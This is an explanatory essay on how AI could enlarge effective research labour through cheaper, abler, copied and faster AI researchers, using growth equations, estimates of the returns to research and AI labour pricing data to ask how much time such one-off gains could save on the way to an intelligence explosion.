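# One-off gains in AI research labour: cheaper, abler, pre-trained and faster researchers, and what they do to AI timelines

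## What is effective research labour, and which one-off gains could AI bring to it?

Effective research labour measures how much research work a laboratory, a field or a whole economy puts into a problem. It is the number of researchers, adjusted for their hours, ability and speed. Economists use it to study why technology advances at the pace it does. It matters in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies hope their systems will take over AI research, and an AI researcher would differ from a human one in all three respects. It could cost less, work through the night, start without twenty years of schooling and run as many copies.

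AI could greatly increase the amount of research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the possible increase from tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems already do research at expert level and cost no more to run than today's systems, so it doesn't predict when the increase would happen.

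Such a jump is a constant-factor gain, which means it multiplies the supply of research labour once but does not determine how fast the supply grows afterwards.

### Counting researchers

An AI laboratory spends its research budget mainly on people and computing hardware, or "compute". It uses experiment compute to train and test models for research, and inference compute to run finished AI systems. When those systems do research, inference compute buys labour. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, said in June 2023, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that salaries at the AI company DeepMind had been larger than the cost of compute for experiments, and that spending had since shifted heavily towards compute.

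Suppose a laboratory employs 100 typical researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and we count this as 100 units of effective research labour. A rival employs only 50 researchers, but they each work 3,000 hours a year (1.5 times as many), their ideas are worth twice as much, and they complete the same steps in half the time. The rival has 50 × 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 300 units.

The multiplication is a book-keeping convention that leaves a lot out. Three hundred ordinary researchers may supply the same total work as those 50, but they would probably take longer to finish a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Chan and colleagues also note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

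Economists can't tell from a payroll how able or fast researchers are, so they use spending to measure research labour. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy explains the method that Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors used in 2020. They divided total research spending by a scientist's wage, which gives the number of scientists the budget could hire if it paid for nothing else. In Clancy's example, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

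Now suppose that only half the budget goes on salaries. The industry then employs 500 actual scientists in both years, sharing $10 million of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million in 2000. The measure counts that equipment as if it were people. This is sensible for Bloom's purpose, since a richer economy should be able to give its scientists better tools, but it is a problem when studying AI, which might multiply the labour while the stock of chips stays the same. Chan and colleagues therefore count labour alone, which gives a lower figure for the returns to research than counting every input would.

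Dividing research spending by the human wage can also undercount research labour once AI systems do the work. If an AI system can do a scientist's year of work for $8,000 of computing time, a budget of $80 million buys 10,000 researcher-years, but dividing by a human wage of $80,000 gives only 1,000.

Effective AI labour therefore needs a different formula. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as C^γ K, where C is the capability of the systems and K is the inference compute that runs them. The exponent γ determines how much capability matters relative to the number of copies. With γ = 2, doubling capability is worth as much as running four times as many copies. The true value of γ is unknown, and they call the link from capability to research effort the hardest of their three terms to measure.

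There is also a limit to how much more AI work can add while some tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines human and AI research work in one formula, with α as the share of research tasks that AI can do. However much AI work is available, total research cannot exceed the human workforce multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With σ = 0.61, the value the paper uses in its calibration, cheaper AI alone can raise total research to at most about six times the human workforce when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths.

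### From labour to progress

More labour is of interest for what it does to technology. Economists of innovation commonly link the two with an equation:

growth of A = θ L^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For computer chips it might be calculations per dollar, and for AI software it might be how much of a given task a fixed stock of hardware can perform. "Growth" means proportional growth, as in 2% a year. L is effective research labour. The constant θ sets the units and accounts for whatever else affects research.

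λ is the parallelisation exponent. It may well be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems do not split into pieces. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The progress multiplier G is the ratio of the pace after a gain to the pace before it, at the same level of technology. With λ = 0.5, a tenfold gain in labour gives G = 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

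β measures diminishing returns: how quickly progress slows as technology improves. Clancy's figures for American corn show it at work. Between 1980 and 2008 research effort stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Growth therefore fell from 1.5% a year to 1%. Technology improved by half and growth dropped by a third, which is what β = 1 gives. Some economists object that a steady 1.5 bushels a year is no sign of ideas getting harder to find. In terms of the equation they are disputing what to call β = 1, since both sides accept the yields.

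Many papers write the equation as dA/dt = θ A^φ L^λ, where dA/dt is the absolute increase in A per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives the version above, with β = 1 − φ. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research (r). It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and its value for AI is disputed.

The equation also implies that raising the level of labour has a different effect from raising its growth rate. If labour grows steadily, technology ends up growing at λ times the growth rate of labour, divided by β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the same result. If λ = 0.5, β = 1 and the research workforce grows by 4% a year, technology ends up growing by 2% a year. If the workforce then jumps tenfold overnight and continues to grow at 4%, technology at first grows by 6.3% a year. The rate drifts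 back towards 2% as the easier advances run out, but technology ends up about 3.2 times as advanced as it would have been at the same date without the jump. If the growth of the workforce had instead risen from 4% to 8%, technology growth would have settled at 4% a year for as long as the faster workforce growth lasted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of rapid progress on growth rates. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. An argument from one-off gains does not depend on this trend continuing.

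The two kinds of gain can also occur together. Chan and colleagues model the case in which AI does all the research, so labour is proportional to software quality, L = kA. Growth of A is then proportional to k^λ A^(λ−β), and it accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. A one-off gain raises k, which speeds up research by the same factor at every level of technology but does not affect whether r is above 1.

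### Five sources of a one-off gain

Labour may become cheaper relative to capital, which for an AI laboratory means hardware. The laboratory could then use more researchers per chip, just as a restaurant that could hire cooks at a tenth of the usual wage would put more cooks at each oven and offer dishes that had needed too much chopping. With cheap AI labour, the laboratory could put more thought into each experiment before running it or, as Shulman expects, use thousands of copies of a weak system where it would have used one person.

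AI could raise the average quality of researchers. Some scientists contribute far more than others. A laboratory cannot hire its best scientist ten times over, but it could run as many copies of its best AI system as its hardware allowed. This would be like giving every pupil in a county the county's best maths teacher. The size of the gain depends on how much better the best researchers are than the average.

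Each human researcher has to be educated separately, because people can't copy their skills to one another. An AI company pays for training once and copies the result, which saves both the teachers' time and the decades that each person spends as a student. This mainly raises the number of researchers at work. It can also raise their quality, because spreading the cost of training across all the copies lets the company afford an education longer than any human life.

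Research also involves serial lags, which are delays that extra people cannot shorten. In AI research the most significant of these appears to be the training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They add that direct evidence is lacking on how far such waits hold back progress. Delays caused by people look easier to remove. A result that comes in on Friday evening may sit until Monday in a human laboratory, whereas an AI system could start on it within seconds. This would save calendar time without adding researchers or making them better.

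A serial speedup also saves calendar time, but it shortens the work itself rather than the waits. Someone who reads ten times as fast as usual can finish a detective novel in an hour and follow the plot, whereas ten ordinary readers who each take a tenth of the book will finish in the same hour without any of them following it. An AI researcher that thinks faster finishes the same chain of reasoning sooner, without the duplication and difficulty of dividing work that keep λ down when a laboratory hires more people.

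### Early versions of the list

Most of these ideas predate the AI systems that have made them urgent. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) traces the general argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who in 1998 modelled an economy in which owners could freely turn computers into skilled labour. He concluded that such an economy would double in size within months.

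Yudkowsky's own contribution lists ways in which human civilisation wastes its brainpower on scientific problems. People must spend many years in school, whereas an AI project could get by with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". Some professionals may produce nothing important, so the number of real contributors may be well below the headcount. Scientists do not work twenty-four hours a day, a loss he puts at a "small integer factor", and they do not spend all their working hours on science. He treats thinking speed separately, along with the objection that fast thinkers would have to wait for slow instruments. The list does not include the price of labour relative to hardware. His aim was to show that an AI could rival humanity at science with far less computing power than a count of human neurons would suggest.

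One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet, in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky argues that AI players could have copied their strongest member's skill to all the others, which the human voters could not do. He concedes in a note that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussions during the game.

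His paper has a section called "One-Time Gains", but there the phrase refers to thresholds that human ancestors crossed in evolution, such as the ability to pass on knowledge through language.

Shulman estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a single advanced chip running an AI as efficient as a human might do the work of 40 or more existing workers, because the AI could work a 168-hour week and would have more education than any person and the ability of the very best. The longer week accounts for a factor of about four (168 hours against 40), which leaves a factor of nine or ten for education, focus and ability combined. He reckoned that with tens of millions of such chips made each year, the workforce would go from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. This was a spoken estimate for a system without major weaknesses, and he expected weaker systems to start speeding up research well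 before that point.

Shulman returned to the subject in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, this time in terms of wages. An AI system works all 8,760 hours of the year and spends no time on education, leisure or retirement. At $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, that comes to nearly $900,000 a year. He treats the most productive people as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

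## If research keeps getting harder, how much time can a one-off gain still save?

A gain that makes progress ten times faster shortens ten years of research to somewhat more than one year. The research workforce would have grown over those ten years, and much of the progress would have come from the larger workforce of the later years. With the gain, a smaller workforce has to do the same research, because most of that growth has not happened yet.

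### From a faster pace to years saved

Suppose effective research labour grows at a constant rate n. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by βA^β shows that A^β rises by βθL^λ a year. Only labour changes in that expression, so a field needs a fixed quantity of research input, meaning L^λ added up over time, to get from today's technology to a given target.

Over T years without a gain, that input accumulates in proportion to e^(λnT) − 1. After a gain it accumulates G times as fast, so the field needs only a time t for which G(e^(λnt) − 1) = e^(λnT) − 1. Solving for t gives:

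t = ln(1 + (e^(λnT) − 1)/G) / (λn)

With the illustrative values λ = 0.5, n = 0.3 (labour growing at a continuously compounded 30% a year) and G = 10, progress that would otherwise take ten years takes ln(1 + 3.48/10)/0.15, or about two years. Speeding up progress tenfold requires a hundredfold gain in labour when λ is 0.5.

| Years the progress would have taken | Years it takes after the gain | Years saved |
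|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| 50 | 34.7 | 15.3 |

The saving levels off at ln G/(λn), which is about 15 years here. At 30% a year, the workforce would have grown a hundredfold in that time anyway. The gain supplies that workforce at once, so it can save at most the time that growth would have taken.

A one-off gain therefore saves less time in a field that is already expanding quickly. If the workforce grows by only 4% a year, the same tenfold speed-up can save up to 115 years. OpenAI's staff grew far faster after late 2022, at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. If labour kept growing at that rate, more than doubling every year, the tenfold speed-up could save at most about five and a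 half years.

### Where the diminishing returns went

The formula does not contain β because the field must solve the same increasingly hard problems with or without the gain, and the gain speeds up work on all of them by the same factor. Diminishing returns affect T, the time those problems would have taken without the gain.

A one-off gain saves more time when research gets harder more quickly, which means a higher β. On its steady path, technology grows at λn/β. With β = 1 and the other values as before, it grows at 15% a year and becomes about 4.5 times as good in ten years. With β = 3, it grows at 5% a year and needs 30 years for the same improvement. The tenfold speed-up cuts those 30 years to about 15, saving nearly 15 years, compared with eight when β = 1.

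The formula only needs labour to grow at a constant rate. Forecasting T from the recent trend also assumes the steady path, because it supposes that the workforce would have kept growing as before. No human workforce can grow at 30% a year for long. Suppose its growth had been about to stop. With β = 1, the 4.5-fold improvement would then have taken 23 years instead of ten, and the speed-up would cut it to 2.3. The saving is 21 years, against eight on the steady path, although the gain and the target are the same. A forecaster who takes T from a period of rapid hiring will therefore understate how much time the gain saves if hiring was going to slow down.

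### When better AI supplies more labour

So far the workforce has grown for reasons of its own. If AI does all the research, labour is instead proportional to the quality of its software, L = kA. Splitting k into inference compute C and a one-off labour gain m turns the growth equation into:

growth of A = θ m^λ C^λ A^(−(β−λ))

If r is below 1, the feedback cancels only part of the diminishing returns, and progress still slows unless compute grows.

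A labour gain of m eventually multiplies technology by m^r if there is no feedback. With feedback, the improved software supplies more labour, which improves the software again. For example, if r = 0.5, a tenfold labour gain first makes software 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as good. That multiplies labour by a further 3.2, which makes software another 1.8 times as good, and so on in shrinking steps. The exponents r + r² + r³ + … add up to r/(1 − r), so the total effect is to multiply software by m^(r/(1−r)) for as long as compute keeps growing.

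With r = 0.5, the tenfold gain eventually makes software ten times as good as it would otherwise have been, compared with 3.2 times without feedback. With r = 0.8, it makes software 10,000 times as good, compared with 6.3 times. Small errors in r greatly change the result with feedback, because 1 − r is in the exponent's denominator.

The contrast disappears when the gain is measured in years. Suppose compute doubles every year. On the steady path, software then doubles every year if r = 0.5 and improves 16-fold every year if r = 0.8. A tenfold improvement in the first case and a 10,000-fold improvement in the second both represent 3.3 years of progress, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the growth of computing power at frontier AI companies at a factor of three to four a year. If inference compute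 for research grew at that pace, a tenfold labour gain would save at most about two years.

The full effect also takes time to arrive. With λ = 0.5, r = 0.8 and compute doubling yearly, software after one year is about 50 times as good as it would have been without the gain, far below the full 10,000 times.

If r is above 1, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. The times add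 up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months, the third lasts four and a half, and progress keeps slowing.

With compute fixed, a one-off gain changes only the starting speed. If each version starts with ten researchers, the accelerating one reaches its limit in 24 days instead of eight months. In the slowing one, the first three doublings take about four weeks instead of nine and a half months, but each doubling still takes 50% longer than the last.

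Software progress can slow down and still produce a large gain if it starts fast enough. Forethought considers a case with r = 0.7 in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. All five together improve software roughly 30-fold in under a year.

Accelerating progress, though, would soon run into limits that the equation leaves out. Chan and colleagues calculate that at historical values of r, software progress would take about 17 months to become ten times faster than it is today. By the equation, a gain with G = 10 would cut that to less than two months, which is shorter than a single large training run.

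### What the historical record implies about r

Nobody has yet observed a laboratory where AI does all the research, so researchers estimate r from past data. On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual reasoning, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the feedback will be strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty once AI supplies the inputs.

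Forethought takes most of its estimates from Epoch AI, which compared gains in the efficiency of software with growth in research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

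The computer-vision figure is the most relevant to modern AI. Epoch AI estimated it by comparing the number of researchers in the field with the fall in the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard, which halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The 5th to 95th percentiles of the estimate run from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1.

Forethought adds a cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The algorithms' median efficiency on large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which would make r about 4. Jobs and degrees are poor measures of algorithm research, because most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm, and Forethought gives the result little weight.

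Forethought then adjusts for what these figures miss. Training efficiency leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then halves the range to 0.5 to 2, because compute grew throughout the historical period and the scenario holds it fixed. All three adjustments are judgements, and together they are large enough to make the difference between a fizzle and an explosion.

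Later work has improved the data somewhat. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, and compared the counts with estimates of software progress. Chan and colleagues report that this gave central values of 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields include 1.

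Published papers are a doubtful measure of the work behind language models, though. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer, the design behind language models, relies on "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research counted, as is plausible for academic work, total input grew more slowly than estimated and the true r is higher.

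They therefore tried a different approach, based on OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85, and the training efficiency of language models at 1.1. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, its estimated share of research spending. If labour gets the remaining third, combined input grew at about 1.15 and r is 0.96, almost exactly the threshold.

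That r applies when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, and labour is a third of the input, each estimate must be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1. The result depends on how well labour can replace compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly warns that a model driven by thinking alone overstates the case if experiments matter a lot.

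The estimates also use training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on inference efficiency, which affects how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the efficiency of AI systems and the range of tasks they can do as separate routes for the feedback, each with a condition that researchers could test against observed growth rates.

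### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A 2020 paper by Bloom and his co-authors provides the best-known evidence for diminishing returns, covering computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

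Both findings mean that β is positive, but neither is enough on its own to show whether r is above 1. Transistor counts rose more than a million-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 20 doublings, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That gives an r of nearly 5, even though each researcher contributed far less to percentage growth at the end than at the beginning. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) draws on Bloom's work for its values of r, which are 5 for chips and 0.32 for economy-wide productivity. With those values, doubling cumulative research would make chips 32 times as good but raise the economy's productivity by only a quarter.

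Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom et al's main result depends on how one defines an idea. The productivity of chip researchers fell 18-fold if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold over the same years if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also object that the definition changes between case studies. Bloom and his co-authors measured chips and crops by percentage growth but medicine by years of life saved, although crop yields, like life expectancy, had risen roughly in a straight line.

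The objection is a fair criticism of the title and the phrase "everywhere we look". It barely affects r for chips, because r compares doublings of transistors with doublings of research and can be calculated without defining an idea. Guzey and colleagues' criticism of the economy-wide figure of 0.32 is more serious. That figure is based on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. They call total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation. If it tracks technology badly, 0.32 could be too high or too low.

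Evidence from firms suggests that a one-off gain could save more time, because research may not be getting harder. Teresa Fort and four co-authors studied more than four decades of data on research spending, patents and growth at American businesses. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the US think tank EIG, summarises their results. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and turn those ideas into growth about as well as before. They attribute slower growth to trends common to all firms, whatever their ideas. EIG suggests that possible causes include slower diffusion of ideas between companies, an ageing population and political lobbying by incumbents.

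A count of ideas could miss a fall in their quality, but the stable link between ideas and firm growth makes this less likely. If Fort and her co-authors are right, Bloom's method attributes a slowdown to research when it had other causes, and r for the economy is higher than 0.32. A gain in research labour might still not speed up economic growth, because the other drags would remain. Their finding also has little bearing on AI software, where estimates of r use the computing power needed for a given task rather than the growth of firms.

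### Spillovers between research fields

A field with r below 1 could still accelerate if its advances speed up other fields that help it in return. Better AI software can help to design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. The 2025 paper by Davidson and colleagues puts such links into one condition for explosive growth:

0.5 f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 f_h > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs: f_A in general research, f_Y in the production of goods and services, f_S in software research and f_h in chip research. The coefficients on the three kinds of research reflect their returns. Software research has a coefficient of about 1, so automating all of it brings the total roughly to the threshold of 1. Also automating 5% of the tasks in each of the other three areas adds 0.325, enough to reach the threshold even if the returns to software research were only about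 0.7.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' follow-up paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), adds a simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The model includes a second loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. The paper finds that the result holds even when some tasks resist automation, if automation advances quickly enough.

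This makes r for software less decisive than it looks in isolation. But chips account for 0.25 of the 0.325 in the simple condition, because of the value of 5 taken from Moore's Law. New chips also need factories and years of construction, so the wider loop would run more slowly than one confined to software. It might sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it would save less time in the first months after a one-off gain.

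### Which data would narrow r?

AI companies hold much of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiment compute and inference compute. With several years of these figures, economists could measure research input directly instead of counting papers. They would also need yearly figures for software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was constant, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up.

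Even with better records, the effects of labour and compute would be hard to separate, because both grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, the historical estimates of r would need little reduction to apply to a world with fixed compute.

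They also suggest testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, a software-driven explosion becomes less likely. But testing whether an improvement holds at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which few organisations outside the leading AI companies can afford.

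## How cheap can AI research labour get, and what is it worth when compute is scarce?

For work that AI systems can already do, AI labour costs roughly a sixtieth as much as a human researcher at autumn 2026 prices. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and cheaper labour does not increase the supply of computers.

### The price of an hour

Laboratories publish little about pay. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered wages for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had financial statements only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, so they filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. They assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay, so a salary of $300,000, for example, would mean total pay of $750,000, or $375 an hour over a 2,000-hour year.

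AI companies charge by the token, with different prices for what a model reads and what it writes. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, on an archive of scanned financial records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens of new input and $20 per million tokens of output. Its average attempt lasted seven minutes and cost $1.56, of which the 16,000 tokens it wrote accounted for only 32 cents. Nearly all the rest went on storing the record of its work and rereading it at each new step.

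Opus cost about $13 per hour of running time, Google's Gemini 4 Argon $8 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol $3. An hour of running time doesn't correspond to an hour of human work, because an agent might finish a person's day of work in ten minutes or spend an hour on something a person would see at a glance.

Chan and colleagues' estimate of 500,000 tokens for a day of research gives a better comparison. Opus cost about $97 in total for every million tokens it wrote, so a day of research would cost about $48, or $6 for each hour the work would take a human. The human researcher costs $3,000 a day, about 60 times as much.

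This assumes that the work succeeds and nobody has to check it. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each completed task costs (c + v)/p. Suppose a $48 attempt succeeds half the time and a researcher spends half an hour, at a cost of $188, checking each one. A completed day's work then costs ($48 + $188)/0.5, or about $470. That makes the AI only six times cheaper than the person, and most of its cost is the time a human spends checking.

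AI models fail at some work however many attempts they get. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six leading models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The ratio of 60 therefore applies only to the part of research that AI can do, not to the price of replacing a whole researcher.

Token prices can also be a poor guide to what a task costs. *DISCERN* (2026) tested agents on scientific work. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 cost about $1.20 per million input tokens and $4.20 per million output tokens, while another model cost roughly ten times as much, at $10 and $50. But the more expensive model needed far fewer tokens, so it cost at most $0.69 per task, compared with $0.58 for GLM-5.3. It also scored higher (about 78 out of 100, against 70).

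Elsewhere, some models cost much more than others. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that a task cost 5.5 cents with a GLM model and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra. Sharing the work among several agents multiplied the cost of a task by 1.7 to 4, depending on how the model tended to behave. A laboratory that builds a large organisation of AI researchers may face similar overheads.

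Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the longer tasks AI agents completed successfully were not expensive compared with what a person would have cost, even though the record an agent rereads grows as it works. When it capped the agents' spending at levels from a quarter down to a thirty-second of human cost, progress towards longer tasks was just as fast. As Redwood Research points out, agents probably succeed on the long tasks that happen to be cheap, so the remaining ones may cost more.

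### From chips to copies

Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers a lab can run as AC/c, where C is the lab's inference compute, c is the compute one AI researcher needs with today's software, and A is software efficiency, which starts at 1. With 100,000 chips for inference and a tenth of a chip per researcher, the lab can run a million researchers. If better software doubles A, the lab can run two million on the same chips.

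The result depends on what counts as one researcher. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as an AI that works by itself for eight hours a day, five days a week, given only a rough instruction. But agents currently spend most of their time waiting for a person's next command, so counting copies can greatly overstate how much work they do.

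A budget gives a separate check on the number of copies. At $6 an hour, a full-time year of AI work (2,000 hours) costs about $12,000. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Spent entirely on AI labour at list prices, that would pay for about 3.3 million full-time workers. Chan and colleagues' figure for OpenAI was 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, so the two methods roughly agree. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the chips and data centres then under construction could run more AI agents than there are workers in the United States.

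No laboratory would devote all its chips to AI labour, because it also needs them for customers, training runs and experiments. A laboratory does not pay the list price for its own model, which includes a profit and helps to recover the cost of training. But when chips are scarce, the real cost of an AI researcher is the value of what the laboratory would otherwise have done with the chips, such as serving customers or running experiments.

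### How fast is the price falling?

Estimates range from a fall of more than 90% a year to no clear fall at all, mostly because they track different prices.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the level. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI's price fell 13-fold a year, based on the cost of completing tasks with different models and settings since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms.

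In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found much slower price declines. He matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026.

| Source | Price tracked | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Completing a task | 92% (13-fold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given benchmark score | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
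| Zhu | A token, at constant capability | 40% |
| Zhu | A token from the same model | 7% |
| Zhu | Completing a task, at constant capability | none established |

Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, so anyone who tracks each model separately misses most of the fall in the price of a given level of capability. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, but the estimate for those months is too imprecise to rule out a modest decline.

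His estimate of a 40% fall in price has a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale show signs that models may have seen the questions during training. Leaving those six out barely changes the ranking of the models but lowers the estimated fall to between 29% and 32%.

Zhu's failure to find a fall in the price per completed task is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. His series also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. He says he cannot use these series to test the 13-fold decline.

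The gap in prices per token is harder to dismiss. Zhu averages over the whole market, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues look for the cheapest model that is good enough. But even the cheapest good-enough models in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper per year, depending on the standard.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from models that need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about five million. The total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, a saving that a price index for tokens would not show, because each token cost more.

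The relevant price for research labour is the price per task, which appears to be falling several-fold a year. Suppose the first AI system that can replace a researcher costs $375 an hour, the same as the researcher it replaces. If its price fell 13-fold each year, it would cost $29 an hour after one year and about $2 after two. If its price fell by only 40% a year, it would cost $135 an hour after two years.

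But these falling prices are for abilities that models already have. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the newest models became 3 to 18 times as expensive to run each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A laboratory can therefore expect its cheap AI researchers to be somewhat less capable than its best ones.

### What cheap labour adds when experiments are scarce

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on experiments. If each researcher costs $750,000, it can employ about 1,300 people, with $1.5 million each for experiments. If AI systems could do all the same work for $12,000 a year each, the same budget would buy about 83,000 researchers, with only $24,000 each for experiments. They could plan experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones sooner, but they could not run 60 times as many experiments.

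Economists use a formula for cases like this, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

research input = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is effective research labour, both set to 1 at today's level. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. Without more compute, research input therefore cannot rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level.

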